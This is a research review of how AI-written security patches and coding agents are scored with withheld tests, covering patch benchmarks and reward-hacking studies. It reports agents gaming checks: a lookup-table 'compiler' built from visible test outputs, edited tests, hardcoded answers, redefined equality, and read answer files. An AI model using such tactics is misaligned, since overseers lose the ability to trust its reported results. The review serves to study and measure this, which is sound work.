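The experts found much the same errors as the other studies. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the tools often set a fixed limit on repetitions without fixing the cause. In Apache Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, a patch that was supposed to stop links from leading outside the target directory also rewrote harmless relative links as absolute ones, so an archive no longer unpacked as its maker intended. In libavif, an image library, a patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

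Team Atlanta had noticed a similar problem while developing its own system. Some of its agents worked quickly but tended to delete functions or make them return early, and these patches passed when a project had few tests of its own. If the system had accepted the first patch to pass, it would have chosen these agents' patches most often. The team instead gave priority to agents that were more likely to produce correct fixes.

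### Why similar failure rates are hard to compare

The studies with comparable figures all find that a large minority of apparently successful fixes are wrong.

| Study | Fixes had already passed | Further check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 11 agents | Original trigger | Withheld triggers | 21% |
| Shen and colleagues, 11 agents | Original trigger | Withheld triggers and behaviour | 45% |
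| Yu and colleagues, 3 systems | Original trigger and existing tests | Developers' new tests | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | Original trigger and existing tests | Two experts | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | Original trigger and existing tests | Two experts | 46% |

The last four figures are close partly by coincidence. PatchBench used stronger models on flaws chosen to be difficult, while PVBench used older models on a broader selection. PatchBench's initial check was also easier to pass, because fixes only had to stop the original trigger. Some of the fixes in its 45% would have failed the existing tests that the other two studies ran first. The 21% is the best available figure for what withheld triggers add by themselves, but it applies only to memory errors whose cause is away from the crash.

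Withheld triggers may also distinguish fixers less well on more ordinary flaws. Wang and colleagues compared Codex with their own repair agent, Kumushi, on 178 flaws not chosen for having a distant root cause. The two agents did about equally well at stopping the original trigger, passing the project's tests and stopping extra triggers made by fuzzing. Experts who didn't know which agent had written each patch then compared the patches for the 144 flaws that both agents had apparently fixed. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and saw no difference for 37. A gap that large would be unlikely if the two agents' patches were equally good (p = 0.0065), but testing with the fuzzed triggers had not shown it.

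## Fixes scored on withheld attack paths

Tests that rely on crashes can't score fixes for flaws that never crash a program, such as path traversal and code injection. In October 2026, Iranmanesh and colleagues released VulnRepairBench, a benchmark that covers both kinds of flaw. Its held-out triggers are hand-written, and each checks for a specific harmful result. The benchmark came with P2Patch, an AI repair system that keeps attacking a fix that has stopped the first trigger. Those further attacks succeeded in 41 of 101 runs.

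### How VulnRepairBench scores a fix

VulnRepairBench has 101 CVEs, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, from 61 open-source repositories. Each CVE has between 1 and 14 held-out triggers that the official fix blocks, 324 in total. Forty of the CVEs also have triggers that still work after the official fix, 66 in total. Every trigger must enter the program through a real entry point and produce the harmful effect.

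Each new fix gets a separate score for each of the two groups. The first score shows whether the fix closes the routes the developers closed, and the second shows whether it closes routes they missed. A copy of the official fix would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

The AI agent that writes the fix sees neither group. It receives the source code and a description of the flaw's type, its location and, where possible, how harmful data reaches it. The description leaves out the CVE number and the agent can't search the web, though its model may reproduce a public fix from its training data.

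Running a trigger has three possible outcomes: the attack works, the fix blocks it, or the run is inconclusive, for example because the program failed to build or the test timed out. Without the third outcome, a fix that broke the program could get a perfect score, since no attack works on a program that doesn't run.

Coverage is the blocked share of the conclusive runs:

coverage = blocked ÷ (blocked + still working)

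Suppose a CVE has five triggers. A fix blocks three, one still works, and the last times out. Coverage leaves out the timeout, so it is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. Counting the timeout as blocked would give 80%, and counting it as a failure would give 60%. Leaving it out is a sensible compromise, but the score is based on only four triggers, and the fifth may also still work.

Iranmanesh and colleagues average coverage over the CVEs, so a CVE with 14 triggers counts no more than a CVE with one. A CVE scores zero if the system produced no acceptable fix. An acceptable fix must pass the automatic checks and a review by two people who don't know which model or setup produced it.

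### Bypasses found after a fix had passed

P2Patch uses two agents, an attacker and a fixer. The attacker turns the description into a working trigger, and the fixer changes the code until that trigger fails. The attacker then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired code. If it succeeds, the fixer must block the new trigger too, and this continues for up to four rounds. A separate program runs the triggers, checks whether they work, and reverses any change the fixer makes to the triggers or the attacker makes to the code.

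The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as both the fixer and the attacker. In 99 of the 101 runs, the fixer stopped the first trigger and the attacker got a chance to bypass the fix.

| Round | Fixes attacked | Fixes bypassed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The later rates come from very few runs. They also don't show that the fixer was getting worse, because a run reached a later round only if its previous fix had failed. The runs that continued probably involve the flaws that can be reached by the most routes. In four runs, the attacker was still finding bypasses in the final round.

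Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a truly distinct bypass. P2Patch rejects a trigger that repeats an earlier command, but it doesn't check whether a new trigger uses a different attack path or only encodes the old attack differently. That distinction matters less for judging whether a fix is complete, because a re-encoded attack that works still gets past the fix. Roundcube's developers had to keep repairing their filter for much the same reason.

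The share of incomplete fixes could also be higher than 41%, since the other 58 fixes only had to withstand a few attempts by one small model. The 41 bypassed fixes were not necessarily all superficial, since some may have corrected the right mistake but fallen slightly short, as the 2016 plexus-utils fix did.

A fix can be incomplete even when an attacker finds no way around it, as happened with a flaw in Hutool, a Java library. The flaw (CVE-2018-17297) let an archive write files outside the target directory during unpacking. When the model worked only from the description, its fix blocked four of the five held-out triggers. When P2Patch first gave the fixer a working trigger, the fixer repaired only the route that trigger used, and its fix blocked one of the five. P2Patch accepted this fix because the attacker found no bypass.

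In that case, seeing a trigger apparently made the fix narrower, but fixers with a trigger did slightly better on average than those without one.

Bypasses were also common when Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from three other developers.

| Model | CVEs with an accepted fix | Runs with a bypass | Coverage, routes the official fix blocks | Coverage, routes it leaves open |
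|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

The bypass rate is a poor way to rank these models because each one attacked its own fixes. A low rate could mean good fixes or weak attacks. GLM 5.2 had the highest bypass rate and also the best final coverage, perhaps because its stronger attacks led it to improve its fixes.

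GPT-5.6-luna scored low mostly because 35 CVEs had no accepted fix and counted as zero. For 26 of those CVEs, the fixer had finished but reviewers rejected its fix. The 66 accepted fixes averaged 90.9% coverage on the first group of triggers.

### What repeated attacks added

To find out what the repeated attacks contributed, Iranmanesh and colleagues compared three versions of the process, all using Claude Haiku 4.5.

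| How the fix was made | Coverage, routes the official fix blocks (101 CVEs) | Coverage, routes it leaves open (40 CVEs) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, from the description alone | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a trigger that the fix must block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With repeated attacks as well | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The small gains from the first trigger could easily be due to chance, but the gains from repeated attacks are much less likely to be (p = 0.002 for the first group and 0.016 for the second). Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The full process cost an average of $2.09 per CVE, compared with $0.45 for one pass.

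On the first group of triggers, 81 of the 101 CVEs scored the same after one pass as after the full process. The fix blocked every trigger in that group for 65 CVEs after one pass and for 76 after the full process. For the other 25, the full process either produced no accepted fix or left at least one of those triggers working.

The held-out triggers also did not detect many of the improvements. Repeated attacks raised the score on the first group for 10 CVEs and on the second for 7. So in at least 24 of the 41 runs where the attacker found a bypass, blocking it changed neither score. Some of those fixes had probably already blocked all the held-out triggers. In other cases, the attacker may have found a route that no trigger covered, which would not be surprising with an average of about four triggers per CVE. A fix can therefore have a perfect score and still be open to an attack that a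 small model can find.

Coverage was lower for the Java flaws than for those in C and C++, both after one pass (73.0% against 85.7%) and after repeated attacks (80.1% against 91.3%). One of the hardest Java cases was a code injection flaw in Spring Boot Admin, a tool for monitoring applications. Of its 14 triggers in the first group, the one-pass fix blocked none and the final fix blocked half. Coverage may be lower for Java because attackers have more ways to write a harmful path or command than to cause a particular memory error. But the kinds of flaw and project chosen also differ between the languages, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

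### Earlier repair systems under the same test

Iranmanesh and colleagues also used the held-out triggers to score three published repair systems, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. This table covers routes that the official fix blocks.

| System | CVEs shared with P2Patch | Its coverage | P2Patch's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN2PATCH | 33 | 60.8% | 92.2% |
| LoopRepair | 39 | 32.5% | 93.0% |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 83.6% | 92.9% |

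LoopRepair gives the clearest example of a weak check. It accepts a fix if one crashing input no longer causes a crash, and by that standard it produced fixes for 30 of 40 CVEs. The held-out triggers could test 29 of these. Ten blocked every trigger in the first group, six blocked some, and 13 blocked none. LoopRepair's score also includes zeros for the ten CVEs where it produced no fix. Without those zeros, its coverage would be about 44%, which is still low for fixes that all passed its own test.

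PatchAgent did much better, blocking every trigger for 12 of 16 CVEs. On attack paths that the official fix leaves open, the three systems scored between 10% and 18% and P2Patch scored between 60% and 67%, though each comparison covers only 6 to 11 CVEs.

These results are not a fair ranking of the systems. The earlier systems started from different information and cost between $0.32 and $0.48 per run, much less than P2Patch. The team that built P2Patch also assembled the benchmark, although it finalized the triggers before scoring and withheld them from every system.

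### Gaps in the official fixes

The 66 triggers that survive an official fix are harder to interpret than the other 324, where the developers' fix confirms that the behaviour needed blocking. For the 66, someone had to judge that the remaining behaviour was part of the same vulnerability. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore call them candidate gaps, and they searched each project's later history for evidence that the developers agreed.

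They could reach a confident answer for 23 gaps in 19 projects. Developers later closed 14 of these, including the one in plexus-utils. The median delay was just over two years, and the longest was nine and a half. In 12 of the 14, the later commit or the issue it resolved described the same defect, which is good evidence that the gaps were real and that developers closed them deliberately. For eight of the 14, the team also ran the trigger on the later version and confirmed that it no longer worked.

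The other nine gaps were still in the projects' latest code in August 2026, between one and a half and ten years after the official fixes. The team reported all nine to the developers. Some may not be exploitable in practice, because the faulty code is in a library or command-line tool that attackers may have no way to reach.

The time between two commits can also be a misleading measure of how long users were exposed. In AntiSamy, a library that removes dangerous code from web content, the second fix came only 13 days after the first, but two releases that were still vulnerable came out in between.

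The benchmark has gaps in the official fixes for 40 of its 101 CVEs, or 40%, far above the 2.6% to 7% found in public records. But 40% is not an estimate of how often official fixes fail in general, because the CVEs are not a random sample:

- The C and C++ cases come from an existing repair benchmark, and 16 of the 41 involve a single library, libtiff.
- The Java cases had to suit a tool that traces harmful data through a program. More than a third are path traversals, a type that practitioners already associate with failed fixes.
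- The team began with 138 descriptions of flaws and kept the 101 for which it could reproduce the flaw and confirm a set of triggers.

Some gaps also count more than once. For example, two CVEs in Yamcs, a system for controlling spacecraft, share one official fix and one remaining gap. But the team could find only the gaps it thought to test for, so some of the other 61 official fixes may be incomplete too. Still, a deliberate search found real gaps that had gone unrepaired for years.

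P2Patch's 62.5% coverage of these routes also does not show that it writes better fixes than developers. The second group contains only attacks that the developers missed, so the developers score zero on it by definition. They score 100% by definition on the first group, where P2Patch scored 84.7%. A fair comparison would need triggers chosen without regard to either fix.

### 1Password's study of six complex flaws

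Another large test produced many more fixes but covered far fewer flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six flaws. The company, which sells password management and other security products, published the study in August and later revised its account.

The six flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging program ActiveMQ, the programming toolkit Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also required the official fix to be complex, with changes in several files, functions or code paths.

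Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, across three sets of working conditions and nine prompts. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, and classified the rest.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

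Most of the failures in the last row were incomplete fixes. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49.3% of all patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The models often focused on the route in the example attack and missed similar routes elsewhere.

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were what 1Password calls "fragile", meaning they try to block the route to a dangerous operation but leave the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, text from a user could reach a component that evaluated it as code. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text before it reached that component. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one that can't run harmful code.

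A fragile patch resembles a superficial fix, but it may happen to block every attack path. It has the same weakness as a blocklist. According to 1Password, 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

The study's main weakness is its grading. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the published rates average their grades. According to *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, the paper later reports that these grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

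The reference fix for the Linux flaw also contained an error. The kernel's developers corrected it in their next commit, but the graders had only the first version. Of 783 AI-written patches for this flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught the error in 24 of those. In Chrome, the graders passed many patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code. These grading mistakes would make the models look better than they were.

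The test conditions could have made the models look worse. The nine prompts deliberately varied in quality. With correct guidance, 31% of patches were complete and free of side effects, compared with about 15% with wrong guidance. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The review found that some prompts called for the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings, below the highest available. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited the models.

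Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. As Wheeler notes, the review calls this figure far too generous as a success rate. The 86% and the 26.0% cover different sets of patches, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that many patches stopped the known attack and failed in some other way, as many did in PatchBench.

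Both sides have an interest in the result. 1Password used the study to launch a research team, and the study's conclusion that AI-written patches need expert review suits a security company. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a programme for repairing open-source software. The 1Password paper had criticised two patches from that programme. 1Password has published all the patches and its testing software, so other researchers can check the disputed grades.

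Even if every patch had been graded correctly, the 26.0% figure would be weak evidence about fixes in general. With thousands of patches, the rate is fairly precise for these six flaws under these conditions, but six flaws are too few to represent all complex flaws, let alone ordinary ones. The success rate also varied considerably between the flaws, so replacing one or two could have changed the average a lot. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not include newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

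## Withheld tests as a measure of reward hacking in coding agents

The studies of AI-written security fixes used withheld inputs to find out whether a fix worked. Other researchers have used withheld tests to measure reward hacking, by checking how much worse a coding agent's program does on tests the agent has not seen. The two main experiments reached different conclusions. One treats the difference in scores as the measure of reward hacking, while the other found that withheld tests added little once a language model had read the code.

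### Overfitting in early program repair

Researchers used withheld tests before language models could repair programs. GenProg, a well-known early repair tool, made random edits to a faulty program, favoured the versions that passed more tests, and combined them until one passed every test. Gabor and colleagues describe an early case in which GenProg had to produce a list-sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's program returned an empty list.

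In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on 998 faulty versions of six short programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a correct solution. When the tools used the instructor's tests to make repairs, the median repair that passed all of those tests passed only 75% of the other set.

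The students' repairs had the same weakness, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between their repairs and the tools' repairs. The students could learn how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but they never saw the tests, so they could hardly have written code to suit particular ones. GenProg's edits were random, not attempts to cheat. The results on the two sets of tests therefore differed even though no one was trying to game either set.

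*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg's repairs to larger programs. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects, but only two of the defects had a correct patch. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Some of the original acceptance tests had checked only that the program exited normally, regardless of its output. When the researchers corrected these tests, added cases that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches for those defects.

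Later studies found similar problems in other collections of bugs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study in which 73% to 81% of automatic patches overfitted their tests.

### How SpecBench measures reward hacking

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that build whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. A second set of tests is withheld from the agent and used only for scoring. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 withheld ones.

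The two sets differ in kind. Each visible test checks one feature, and most withheld tests combine several. In the task of building a database, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A withheld test might ask for all three in one query. The benchmark's measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

reward hacking gap = visible pass rate − withheld pass rate

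A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the withheld ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this gap reflects gaming because the withheld tests add no new requirements. The specification requires every combination of features they cover and states that people will use the features together. The reference version passes both sets, so the tests can be passed, and any program that met the specification would pass both. They conclude that if a program passes the visible tests but fails the withheld ones, the agent has optimised for the visible tests at the expense of the specification.

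### Results by model and task length

The experiments used Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the withheld tests varied much more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and withheld scores, but even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

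Gaps also grew with the length of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference version under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. For every tenfold increase in length, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only a tenth of runs exceed) rose by about 27 points, although the paper's abstract presents a nearly identical figure as growth in the gap generally. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

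Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues used an outer program that repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to develop further. They tried three selection methods, and none eliminated the gap. In several settings, the worst gaps grew as the search went on.

One run produced a clear case of reward hacking. Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The outer program that ran the search discarded the real compiler and made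 the lookup table the final answer because the table had the higher visible score.

### When an honest agent shows the same gap

Deliberate exploits were rare among the SpecBench programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. Gaps more often arose because agents built each feature separately and failed to make the features share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

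An honest agent could produce such a gap. Suppose an agent takes no shortcuts and debugs its program until every visible test passes, but each feature still fails in 5% of the uses that no visible test covers. If these failures are independent, a withheld test that combines three features passes with probability 0.95³, or 86%, so the gap is 14 points. With five features, it is 23 points. For an equally honest but less skilled agent whose features fail in 15% of such uses, the gaps would be 39 and 56 points.

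This honest agent would also reproduce both of SpecBench's main trends. Weaker models would have larger gaps because the features they write fail more often, and longer programs would have larger gaps if they contain more features that must work together. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute the effect of length to the growing number of connections between parts of a program. Both trends are also compatible with gaming, so they do not help decide between the two explanations.

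In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features. This should have closed the gap if agents had the skill and only lacked a reason to use it. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 withheld tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations were hard to implement. If so, at least part of the original gap on those tasks came from lack of ability.

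The gap is hard to interpret even as a measure of quality, because it depends on two scores. A program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero. The real compiler that the search discarded had a gap of only 10 points, although it failed more than half of the withheld tests.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built outside SpecBench, under human supervision. The compiler passed all the tests its developers had used, a large public collection of C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the withheld ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of its failures involved invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which a compiler should reject. The public collection contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

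Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking by a human-guided project. But the compiler's developers did not work from SpecBench's visible tests, so they cannot have gamed those tests. They may have relied too heavily on their own tests or cared mainly about compiling valid programs. Failing to meet an untested requirement is a real defect, but if it counts as reward hacking, so does almost any bug that the tests missed.

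The broader usage is defensible because some formal definitions of reward hacking require only that a score improves while the true objective does not, whatever the agent intended. Zhao and colleagues adopt such a definition, and under it a badly integrated database counts as reward hacking. They also describe the gap more modestly, as showing how far visible test results can overestimate a program's quality. The evidence supports that description well, but not their stronger claim that a positive gap reflects an agent gaming the tests.

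*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates "unearned" passes from reward hacking, a distinction that SpecBench's gap does not capture. A weak test can accept bad work that nobody designed to exploit it. In one example, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the scoring rules required an existing one. The agent's pass was unearned, but there was no sign that it had exploited the grader.

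### EvilGenie's comparison with judges and human reviewers

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues checked whether withheld tests find the cases that people would call reward hacking. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They withheld some tests, checked whether the agent had edited the visible tests or the script that runs them, and had language models judge the final code. Human reviewers then examined the 27 solutions that these methods had flagged or that otherwise looked doubtful.

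Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, and some were almost impossible to pass honestly. The main experiment ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 154 problems. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a withheld one.

| What reviewers found in these 14 solutions | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
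|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2 | 5 |
| A heuristic that works only for some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| An honest attempt that was too slow or missed a case | 4 | 0 |

On the clear problems, only two of the nine solutions with a gap were definite reward hacking, and four were honest. The heuristics fall between these two categories. Some computed the right answer for small inputs and returned a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned, but acknowledge they might be a reasonable best effort by an agent that cannot solve the problem. The honest solutions each failed one withheld test, so a stricter threshold might have excluded them.

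The withheld tests also missed cases. Of the five definite reward hacks the three agents committed on the clear problems, only two passed the visible tests and failed a withheld one. In two others, Claude Code hardcoded some of the answers but still failed the visible tests. In the fifth, Gemini edited the test script although its solution was correct and passed everything. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed all the withheld tests, because those tests did not include the inputs that would have exposed them.

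The language-model judges did much better. Each judge read the problem and the final code and classified the solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues concluded that withheld tests added very little to the judges. They later tested more models using a judge without withheld tests.

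These results are based on only 12 confirmed cases among 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code. The reviewers mainly read solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so a hack that fooled every judge and passed every test would probably not be counted among the judges' errors. Gabor and colleagues could not read all the other solutions, but they spot-checked some and think such hacks are unlikely.

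They still see some use for withheld tests, which cost less than a judge and, unlike a judge, cannot be misled by instructions hidden in the code. In a large study, researchers could use the tests to choose which solutions to examine more closely.

### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

EvilGenie withholds a random sample of the original tests, so the visible and withheld tests are of the same kind, and a heuristic that passes one set often passes the other. SpecBench deliberately makes its withheld tests harder, which exposes many more faulty programs but also catches more honest mistakes.

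The length of the code matters too. A contest solution usually fits in one short file, where a list of stored answers is easy to notice. A judge would have much more trouble with a 30,000-line database program, where the fault might be a missing connection between two parts.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides direct evidence that judges find longer and more complicated work harder to assess. Two Claude models judged records of agents that had all passed tests contradicting their instructions. The judges detected 86% to 89% of these cases on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from SWE-bench, in which agents try to resolve reported issues in real software projects. In one case that a judge missed, the agent had justified the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would continue to work. Zhong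 and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

The judge's ability also matters. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared attempts to game a completion score with honest failures that had the same gap between apparent and real progress, so judges could not use the size of the gap to tell them apart. Small models could not reliably separate the two. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged only one of 35 honest failures and reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest failure 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample had only 14 exploits, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93.

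The tasks therefore explain much of the disagreement about judges. Extending EvilGenie's result to large programs would require further testing, and judges have improved since some of these experiments, which used models from 2025. The disagreement about withheld tests also comes from different definitions of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues compared the tests with human judgments, which could show that a gap was a false alarm, while Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking by the gap, so they count any gap as reward hacking.

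### Tests that contradict the specification

ImpossibleBench avoids the problem of the honest but weak agent by making honest success impossible. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter existing programming tasks so that the tests conflicted with the written instructions. In some tasks, they changed one expected answer to a wrong one, for example from 2 to 3. In others, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different answer for the same input.

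The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent fails the tests whether it solves the task correctly or lacks the skill to solve it. It can pass only by breaking an instruction, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. To ensure this on the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the original developers' solution could still pass.

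GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the contest problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or counted how often a test called a function so that they could return different outputs for the same input. Some redefined equality in the program so that any comparison would succeed.

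Two of the results are the opposite of what we would expect if lack of skill explained them. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models also cheated more often on altered versions of easy tasks than on altered versions of hard ones. In SpecBench, by contrast, gaps were smaller for stronger models and shorter tasks. Both benchmarks use the term "reward hacking", but they probably measure different things.

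The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The instructions made no significant difference to performance on the original problems, so lack of ability cannot explain the change. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

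But the loosest instructions also told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that passed them obeyed one instruction and broke another. Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a mistaken test may even be desirable, although the agents were told not to. They also consider reward hacking more worrying on solvable tasks, where ImpossibleBench cannot measure how often it happens. An agent might cheat only when no honest solution exists.

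### Planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task solvable and adds a shortcut that a program can detect. The tasks are text-based games instead of coding tasks, but the agent can use a simulated file system much like a programmer's. In a word-guessing game, one file contains the answer. If the agent opens that file, the software records a hack, whether or not the agent goes on to win.

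Other games contain a planted bug. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent reads.

Across 21 games and 12 models, agents used a planted shortcut in an average of 17.2% of three-game sessions. Averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also depended strongly on the type of shortcut. Agents exploited a bug in 34.8% of sessions but tampered with an opponent's text in only 3.8%. A model that often used one type of shortcut might never use another, so a single test would be a poor guide to its general behaviour.

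Most models used shortcuts more often as a game became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but did not stop them. Roth and colleagues take this as a sign that instructions alone are not enough.

The software records both what the agent did and whether it won, so a weak agent that plays fairly and loses has a hack rate of zero. The four benchmarks treat such honest failures quite differently.

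| Benchmark | What counts as reward hacking | How it scores an honest but faulty attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | A lower pass rate on withheld tests | As reward hacking, if the attempt does better on the visible tests |
| EvilGenie | Conduct that a human reviewer confirms | As legitimate, if the reviewer recognises it |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | As no cheating, because the attempt fails the test |
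| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Using a planted shortcut | As no hack, unless the agent triggers the shortcut by accident |

ImpossibleBench and Hack-Verifiable Environments can show that an agent committed a particular forbidden or suspicious act, which a difference in pass rates cannot. But the act does not fully establish the agent's motive. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak player may trigger a bug without understanding the rules. The standard instructions for their word game did not prohibit reading other files. Their best evidence of intent is that some agents acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and that in a series of ten word games, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again.

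A planted shortcut can reveal only whether an agent uses that shortcut. SpecBench did not plant the lookup-table compiler, and a benchmark that checked only for edited test files would have missed it. The withheld tests caught it because they did not depend on predicting how an agent might cheat. The test results alone could not show whether the compiler was a cheat or an honest failure, but a reviewer who opened the file could easily tell.

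Records of an agent's actions can also show reward hacking that tests of its finished work do not. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an experiment that used both. Any change to the test files counted as reward hacking, and some of the agents that made such changes still submitted a correct answer, as Gemini had in EvilGenie. Comparing pass rates on the visible and withheld tests would not have identified those agents, since a correct program passes both.

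## Design choices in published held-out tests

A fix's score on a held-out test can be wrong if the fixer has seen the scoring triggers or remembers the official fix, if a trigger doesn't exercise the intended flaw, or if the test fails to run. PatchBench and VulnRepairBench, the two benchmarks built most directly around withheld triggers, address these problems in different ways.

| | PatchBench | VulnRepairBench |
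|---|---|---|
| What the fixer receives | One trigger and the sanitizer's report | A description of the flaw and, in some set-ups, triggers made during the run |
| Source of the withheld triggers | Fuzzing | People |
| Reference fix | The developers' fix, after a manual check and trimming | The official fix as released |
| Triggers that survive the reference fix | Left out | Scored separately |
| Checks on legitimate behaviour | Harmless inputs, program output and project tests | Project tests and two human reviewers |
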